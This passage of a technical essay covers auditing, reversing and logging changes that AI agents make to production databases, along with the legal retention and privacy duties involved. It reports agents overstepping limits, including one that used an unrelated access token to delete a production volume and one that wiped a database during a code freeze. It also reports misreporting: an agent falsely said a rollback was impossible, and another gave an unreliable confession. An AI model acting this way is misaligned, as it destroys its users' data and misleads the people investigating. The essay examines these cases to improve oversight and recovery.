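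Reads are harder to trace because a history table doesn't record them. pgAudit can log SELECT statements, but the shop only switched it on for writes and structural changes, and its log lines wouldn't list the rows read anyway. The investigator could treat every transaction that read the customers table as dependent. That would miss very little, but it would include nearly every order since 14 September. Reading the code of the programs that use the balance gives a shorter list, but the investigator has to know about all of them.

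Some dependencies exist outside the database. For example, a customer may have ordered a scarf because she saw 10 euros of credit in her account, and no log would record her reason.

### Restoring 366 balances and correcting nine

PostgreSQL can't roll back transaction 90211 because it has already committed, so the shop has to run a compensating transaction, which counteracts the effect of an earlier one. In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem built a scheme called sagas around this idea. A saga is a long job split into transactions T₁ to Tₙ, most of which have a compensating transaction ready. If the job fails after T₃, the system runs the compensating transactions C₃, C₂ and C₁. In the meantime, other programs can see and use the intermediate results, as the billing job did here.

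For 366 customers, nothing has touched the balance since the mistake, so the shop can restore the old value. It should restore only that column. If Erik has corrected somebody's address in the meantime, putting back the whole old row would also put back the old address. With the 366 customers in a table called `reversal_list`, the transaction begins like this:

```
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO reversals
VALUES ('incident-12', '90211', pg_current_xact_id());

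UPDATE customers c
SET credit_eur = r.old_credit
FROM reversal_list r
WHERE c.id = r.customer
  AND c.credit_eur = r.new_credit;
```

The last condition skips any customer whose balance has changed since the investigator made the list. The shop commits only if PostgreSQL reports 366 updated rows. Otherwise, it rolls back and investigates again.

The other nine need different treatment. Customer 5260, also invented, already had 15 euros of credit before the mistake:

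| Customer | Before the mistake | After it | After the billing job | If the shop restores the old value | If it subtracts 10 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5107 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | -6 |
| 5260 | 15 | 25 | 19 | 15 | 9 |

Restoring the old value would erase the job's change and give customer 5260 back 6 euros that she has already spent on an invoice. Subtracting 10 euros leaves her with 9 euros, the amount she would have had without the mistake.

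The same subtraction leaves customer 5107 at minus 6, because the job's behaviour depended on the balance it found. It spends whichever is smaller, the balance or the invoice total. If s is a customer's balance before the mistake and v is the invoice total, then:

balance without the mistake = s − min(s, v)

balance after subtracting 10 = s − min(s + 10, v)

The two are equal when v ≤ s, which means the customer's own credit would have covered the invoice anyway. Customer 5107 had no credit of her own, so without the mistake she would have paid the 6 euros by card and her balance would still be 0. The minus 6 is therefore money the shop never collected.

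Suppose three of the nine are like customer 5260 and six are like customer 5107. The shop subtracts 10 euros from the three. For the other six, it makes more sense to set their balances to zero and write off the 41 euros they have spent between them than to bill them for the shop's own error. Customer 5107 ends up with the same balance as if the shop had restored the old value, but the 6 euros now appear in the books as a loss that somebody approved. If the shop had instead subtracted 10 euros from all 375 in one statement, and the table had a rule against negative balances, PostgreSQL would have rejected the whole statement.

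The reversal also changes 375 customers' records, so it needs its own entry in the audit trail. The entry should link to 90211 and contain the customer list, the method for each group, the sum written off, and who wrote, authorised and executed the reversal. The original history rows must stay. If somebody deleted them during the clean-up, an auditor would find 375 balances that fell for no visible reason.

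### Checking the whole task before it commits

Catching the mistake before the commit would have taken much less work. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes a way for agent systems to do this. It defines an agentic transaction as a sequence of steps τ = ⟨r₁, …, rₙ⟩. Each step rᵢ = (cᵢ, aᵢ, fᵢ) consists of the context given to the model, the action it takes through a tool, and the resulting feedback. The transaction commits only if the outcome meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back the effects or compensates for them.

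An ordinary database transaction has no condition of this kind, so PostgreSQL did not reject Dana's UPDATE. An agentic transaction covering r-17 could have compared the UPDATE's 412 rows with the 37 customers in her message and blocked the commit.

The prototype, ACID-Agent, splits a task into cycles of exploring the data, running code and validating the result. During validation, a small language model measures how much the evidence from exploration changes the probability of the generated code. If the evidence makes little difference, the code may not be based on it, so the system tries again, up to twice per cycle. Sun and colleagues apply a related check to critical decisions such as filter conditions, where Dana's agent went wrong.

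On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, the prototype scored 74.6% with the model Qwen3.5-397B, against 64.0% for the Claude Code harness running the same model. With GLM-5.2, the gap was only 3.2 points, and the cost rose from $0.12 to $0.61. In one of the six subject areas, letting failed attempts affect later steps cut the score from 90.0% to 78.3%.

These results are encouraging for keeping an agent's mistakes out of its later work, but they don't measure the reversal of changes to a live database. The prototype discards failed steps from its own workspace before any billing job has used their results. The definition also covers undoing only "recoverable effects", and deciding which effects were recoverable was the hard part for the nine customers.

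The agent's memory may also need correcting. If the support agent saved a note after r-17 saying that late deliveries are best credited by region, it could repeat the mistake even after the shop fixes the balances. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep such information between tasks, and found more work on storing and retrieving it than on governing or recovering it.

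### PocketOS and a deletion without SQL

The deletion at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, shows what a database log can't capture. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a `volumeDelete` request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The request deleted the volume, the disk that holds the database's files, in nine seconds.

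The agent sent its request to Railway, which removed the disk that stored the database. Statement auditing would have had nothing to log, because the agent didn't send a DROP or DELETE command to the database. Any history tables and log files on that disk would have been lost too.

In an interview for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, Crane showed two useful records that existed elsewhere: Cursor's session log and the deletion event in Railway's dashboard. An investigator could match the two using the volume's identifier, which the command contains. Railway's record alone probably wouldn't identify the agent. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the interface treated the request like any command from a person or a deployment pipeline.

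Crane wrote his post before the recovery and Abdelwahab wrote his afterwards. They differ on several points:

| | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | On the same volume, so deleted with it; the newest usable one was three months old | Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site |
| Token | Every token has full access | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account |
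| Recovery | No answer after more than 30 hours | Database recovered with all its data |

Crane was right about the volume's own backups but didn't know about the offsite ones. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion made backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane had good reason to think the data was permanently lost. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April, that the same request deletes data immediately and permanently.

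Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both say the restoration took 30 minutes from when they were in contact, according to Good Morning America (2026). The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, according to the same report, or on Monday 27 April, according to the date on the message in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), so PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days or more. An incident record should give both the time the technical work took and the time customers were affected.

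In the meantime, PocketOS ran on the three-month-old backup and rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When the original data came back, the company presumably had to merge two versions of its database. The nine customers in Dana's case pose the same problem on a much smaller scale.

Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions through this interface, during which a customer can undo them. The delay doesn't help with commands run inside the database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer asked, after a DROP command, for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The customer was told that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards cover volume deletion.

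### A production database in the wrong field

In July 2026, another agent destroyed a database with a command that would have left more evidence in the server's log. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) quotes the opening of a Reddit post in which the developer said Claude Code wiped the entire database "within 10 mins". The developer had given Claude Opus 5 access to the production database of a personal project. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure, and gave the production database's address as that of the "shadow database".

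Will Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma uses the shadow database as scratch space and empties it at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Madden works for Prisma and is promoting a new version that doesn't need a shadow database, but his explanation is more credible because it describes a flaw in his own company's product.

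The Russian journalist Antipov (2026) gives the most detailed retelling of the post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The reset affected all 22 tables. Prisma then began rebuilding them from outdated migrations, so two tables missing from those migrations disappeared completely. Backups restored only part of the data, and the developer had to refill the rest from other sources.

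If logging for structural changes had been on, the server's log would have recorded the removal of these tables. But Prisma, not the model, issued the commands, so the agent's trace would contain only a comparison command with a database address in the wrong field. An investigator needs both records to understand the incident, and the trace has to include the address. Such an address often contains a password, so the harness should remove the password and keep the server and database names.

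According to Antipov, the agent noticed the damage within minutes, stopped, and told the developer that the database was gone. This warning was useful and easy to check by looking at the tables. An agent's claims about recovery also need checking, because a wrong one could lead someone to rebuild data that can still be restored. Madden links to a July 2025 case in which an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, wiped the investor Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze. Lemkin wrote at the time that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked.

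### Why a confession isn't evidence of cause

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, hadn't checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this reply as the agent "on the record", and news outlets repeated it as a confession.

A language model answers such a question by generating new text from the text in its context. Here, that presumably included the project's rules, the command, the news that production data was gone, and a question that implied fault. The model has no separate record of what led it to produce the command. ServiceNow reports that Hacker News users debated whether the answer came from the original session or from a new one in which Crane had asked the model to interpret the events. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has a reason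 to overstate the need for controls, but its advice to demand session logs instead of "AI-generated narratives" is sound.

An investigator can test how much an agent's confession adds by giving the same transcript to a different model and asking it to explain the deletion in the first person. If the second model writes much the same confession, the original adds nothing about the cause beyond what anyone could infer from the transcript.

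Parts of the agent's answer are still worth checking. It said that it hadn't read Railway's documentation, and the session log would show whether it had opened those pages. However, no log entry can directly confirm its claim that it guessed. Reasoning stored before the deletion would be better evidence if it contained the same assumption, though even that reasoning can leave out what influenced the model.

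The agent may also have confessed to too much. One of the rules it quoted prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands". Deleting a volume isn't a command in git, the tool that manages versions of code, so the agent admitted to breaking a rule that, as worded, didn't cover what it had done. A company that accepted the confession without checking it might conclude that its rules were adequate and the agent ignored them, when one of them needed rewriting.

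As with m-204, rerunning the stored session repeatedly would reveal more about the cause. PocketOS could do this against a fake version of Railway's interface, with and without a "production" label on the volume.

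## Keeping the records: legal duties, personal data and storage

An investigator can rerun m-204 or look up an old balance only while the shop still has the records. Some laws and industry standards set a minimum time for keeping them. Data protection law limits how long the shop may keep them, because prompts and row changes contain customers' personal details.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is on the market and in use. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where the logs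 must include who verified the results. Zhao notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. A provider develops a system or markets it under its own name, and a deployer uses it at work. A company that builds an agent for its own staff can be both. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the minimum for deployers as six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers.

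The six-month retention period applies to logs that the AI system generates automatically. The harness's trace clearly fits that description, but a database's change events may not, because the database produces them for any program that writes to it. A company could perhaps comply while deleting its records of row changes after three days, the default in SQL Server's change data capture.

An AI system isn't high-risk just because it is an agent. The high-risk category covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also covers AI in certain regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. A provider can exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural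 task, but has to document that assessment. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption.

Dana's agent probably falls outside all of this. The agent in flashdba's hypothetical case could be high-risk if it also judged whether the customer was creditworthy.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, citing late standards and late national authorities. It leaves the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. The Commission may also limit Articles 12 and 19 for some products where product law already gives equivalent protection.

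Texts that still give August 2026 for these duties are out of date, including Sharif's draft, which appeared more than three weeks after the change took effect. The draft also places the six-month minimum in Article 12(1). It recommends keeping logs for 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for all others, but neither recommendation is a legal duty.

A high-risk system already in use before the new dates has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Replacing an agent's language model or giving it write access could well count as a significant change, so a team that updates its agent every few months shouldn't rely on this exception.

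The standards that would translate Article 12 into a list of fields to log aren't ready. DIN, the German standards body, lists ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, as a final draft in *Artificial intelligence*. An older iTeh Standards entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gives June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version. A separate European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It is unclear whether that draft has advanced, so a company should check its status before relying on it.

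### Rules that apply with or without AI

Three older sets of rules are more specific about databases. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information, and to give each user a unique name or number. It doesn't require them to record the previous value when data is changed. Its six-year retention period applies to required documentation, and lawyers disagree on whether that includes routine logs. The US health department proposed a stricter version in January 2025, so it's worth checking the current text.

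21 CFR Part 11 applies to electronic records that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires from companies such as drug manufacturers. It requires time-stamped audit trails of entries that create, modify or delete records, and changes must not obscure earlier information. A pgAudit line like the one for Dana's UPDATE would not meet this requirement because it lacks the old balances. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself. In guidance from 2003, the FDA said it would not normally enforce some of these audit trail provisions, but companies still have to follow the underlying rules for their products.

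PCI DSS is a contractual standard for organisations that handle payment cards. Under Requirement 10 of version 4.0.1, each log entry must record the user, event type, time, outcome, origin and affected resource. Organisations must keep the logs for 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. Sharif's draft maps its format to version 4.0.1 but cites 10.5 for log protection and 10.7 for retention, which are the numbers from version 3.2.1. In version 4.0.1, 10.3 covers protection and 10.5 covers retention.

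| Rule | Old values | Named individual | Minimum retention | Effect of a shared agent account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Only for remote biometric identification | Six months | No express ban, but tracing depends on the harness's log |
| HIPAA Security Rule | No | A unique identifier for each user | None stated for logs | Conflicts with unique identification unless another log separates the users |
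| 21 CFR Part 11 | Yes | The operator; each electronic signature belongs to one person | As long as the record itself | Hides the operator, and the agent can't sign for a person |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | No | A user identifier, normally unique to one person | 12 months | Programs may have accounts, but people may log in through them only in exceptional cases |

In the reconciliation example, somebody used the password for the agent's own login, `support_agent`, to make two changes in a console. If the database had held card data, PCI DSS would have required the company to attribute both changes to an individual, which it couldn't have done from the login alone.

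### Personal data in a log that nobody may edit

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in many situations. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so a duty to log doesn't permit a company to keep everything.

In the invented example, customer 5107 asks the shop in December to erase her data. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for legal duties and legal claims, so the shop may have to keep the invoice and the correction to her balance. But if the input to m-204 also contained a support ticket in which she mentioned an illness, the shop probably has no good reason to keep that text once the investigation is over.

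If the shop deletes the entry, its hash chain breaks, and an auditor can't tell a lawful erasure from a cover-up. Several methods avoid this problem, but each loses some evidence.

#### Digests in place of content

The simplest approach is to store the text separately and record only its digest in the chained log, as Sharif's format does. The shop can then delete the text without affecting the chain, but the digest is of little use as evidence unless another copy of the text survives.

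Sharif's draft claims that the digest can't be reversed, which is misleading for data that somebody can guess. Suppose that the log contains the digest of this statement:

```
UPDATE customers SET credit_eur = credit_eur + 10 WHERE id = 5107
```

Anyone who knows the agent's usual wording can hash it with each customer number until the digest matches. If the shop has 100,000 customers, a laptop can compute all the digests needed, at most 100,000, in under a second. A date of birth within the last century has only about 36,500 possible values. The EU's data protection regulators therefore treated hashing as pseudonymisation in a 2014 opinion, so hashed personal data remains subject to data protection law.

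A keyed digest also depends on a secret key, so an outsider can't use it to test guesses about the original data. The shop can still do so until it destroys the key. After that, the shop also can't use the digest to confirm that a copy is genuine.

#### Tombstone entries

If personal data is already in the chain, Sharif's format replaces the entry with a tombstone. For t-88, the procedure would be:

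1. Keep the entry's identifier, time and link to the previous entry.
2. Delete the rest of the content.
3. Add the reason and date of deletion and the original type of action.
4. Store the entry's original hash in a field called `tombstone_hash`.

The next entry contains the hash of the original text, which no longer matches the tombstone. The checking program therefore has to accept `tombstone_hash`, although nobody can recompute it once the content is deleted. An employee who wanted to hide the number 412 could replace the entry with a tombstone, copy in the old hash and cite an erasure request, and the check would still pass.

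To prevent this, the shop should append a separate entry for every erasure, with the request's number and the name of the person who approved it. An auditor can then look for tombstones without a matching request. Sharif's tombstone also sets the outcome to "success" whatever it was before, so the log would no longer show that a tool call had been refused. The draft recommends keeping a digest of the full content if the original entry had one, and someone may again be able to guess the content from that digest.

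#### Clearing or locking the encrypted text

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks each tool call against a policy outside the agent's control and logs the decision. The gateway encrypts sensitive content and stores it in separate columns. Each row's hash covers the decision and digests of the content, but not the encrypted content, so the gateway can clear the encrypted columns without changing any hash. It marks the row as redacted and appends an entry for the redaction. An auditor can still see whether the gateway allowed or refused the call at that point, but can no longer see the call's full arguments.

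Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", a term that usually means destroying an encryption key. But aiAuthZ uses one master key for everything, so it can't destroy the key for just one customer. It deletes the encrypted text instead. Old backups may still contain that text, and the master key would still decrypt it. The digests in the chain also remain, with the weakness described above.

The gateway passed all 58 of its software tests, which cover erasure, but the tests come from the paper's only author, and the paper doesn't report any attempt to recover erased content from backups. In the main experiment, the gateway blocked every dangerous call that 15 models attempted for a user without the necessary role. Kodathala acknowledges that a policy denying such calls would be expected to do this. The result gives little indication of the log's value as evidence. The gateway holds the keys that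 authenticate users' messages, so it could forge a message from Dana, and its records wouldn't convince an outsider who distrusts the company.

A design with separate keys would deal better with backups:

1. Create a random key for each customer, and store it outside the log.
2. Encrypt the customer's details with that key before writing an entry.
3. Calculate the entry's hash from the encrypted text.
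4. When the customer has a valid erasure request, destroy every copy of the key.
5. Append an entry that records the erasure.

The chain still verifies because the encrypted text hasn't changed. Copies of that text in old backups become unreadable too. The log contains no digest of the readable text, so nobody can use one to guess the content. The shop has to find every copy of the key, including those in backups of the key store. The GDPR doesn't mention this technique, so whether it counts as erasure depends on whether anyone could still reasonably recover the data.

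This works well for change events, since each of the 412 events concerns one customer. It is harder for prompts, because one block of text can contain several customers' records. If the agent had read 20 customers' records before m-204, destroying the key for the whole block to erase one customer's data would also erase evidence about the other 19. The harness would have to encrypt each customer's part separately.

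| Method | What an auditor can still check | Evidence lost | Remaining privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest only | Whether a surviving copy is genuine | The text, once every copy is gone | Guessing the text |
| Tombstone | That an entry existed at that position | Content, outcome and an independently checkable hash | Guessing from a retained digest |
| Cleared content, as in aiAuthZ | The chain and each decision | Full arguments and results | Backups and digests |
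| Destroyed customer key | The chain, and any fields outside the encrypted part | That customer's values in every entry | A surviving copy of the key |

For t-88, the shop could leave the transaction number, the row count and the identifiers unencrypted. If customer 5107's details were gone by 2028, an auditor could still confirm that the agent had changed 412 rows, but couldn't check the customer's old balance from this log.

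### What to keep in full

Storage needs are easy to estimate. Suppose that agents at a larger, invented company make 50,000 transactions a day, each changing 20 rows, and that each change event takes 600 bytes:

50,000 × 20 × 600 bytes = 600 MB a day, or 219 GB a year

If the company also stores 30 KB of prompts for each transaction, that adds:

50,000 × 30 KB = 1.5 GB a day, or about 548 GB a year

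Prompts therefore take two and a half times as much space as the row changes. At about 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for basic cloud storage, storing a full year of both would cost roughly 15 dollars a month. Searchable log services cost considerably more. Prompts also contain free text about customers, much of it irrelevant to the change, and that is a better reason to delete them than the cost of basic storage.

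The company might decide on this schedule, assuming that customers sometimes dispute a balance up to two years later:

| Record | Per day | Keep for | Space needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row changes with old and new values | 600 MB | Two years | 438 GB |
| Tool call records of 1 KB, with statement and identifiers | 50 MB | Two years | 37 GB |
| Prompts | 1.5 GB | Six months | 275 GB |

This comes to about 750 GB before compression. Six months would also meet the AI Act's minimum if one of the agents turned out to be high-risk, but a company under PCI DSS must keep its required logs for at least 12 months. Once the prompts are gone, an investigator can still trace a balance to a statement and a tool call, but can no longer look for the misleading note that caused the agent's mistake.

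Much of each prompt is probably identical across transactions. If 24 of the 30 KB are standing instructions and tool descriptions, the harness can store each version once and refer to it by number. The remaining 6 KB per transaction add up to 300 MB a day, or 55 GB over six months. An investigator can still reconstruct the exact prompt if the company keeps the old versions.

The average also doesn't show occasional large changes. One mistaken UPDATE on a million rows would produce 600 MB of change events, as much as a normal day. The audit storage needs room for that, because the company will most want to investigate the largest mistakes.

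Some content shouldn't enter the log. If a customer types a card's three-digit security code into a chat, a full copy of the prompt will contain it. PCI DSS forbids merchants from keeping that code after the payment has been authorised, even if it is encrypted. The harness should remove the code before storing the prompt and mark where it was, so that an investigator knows the stored text differs from what the model received.
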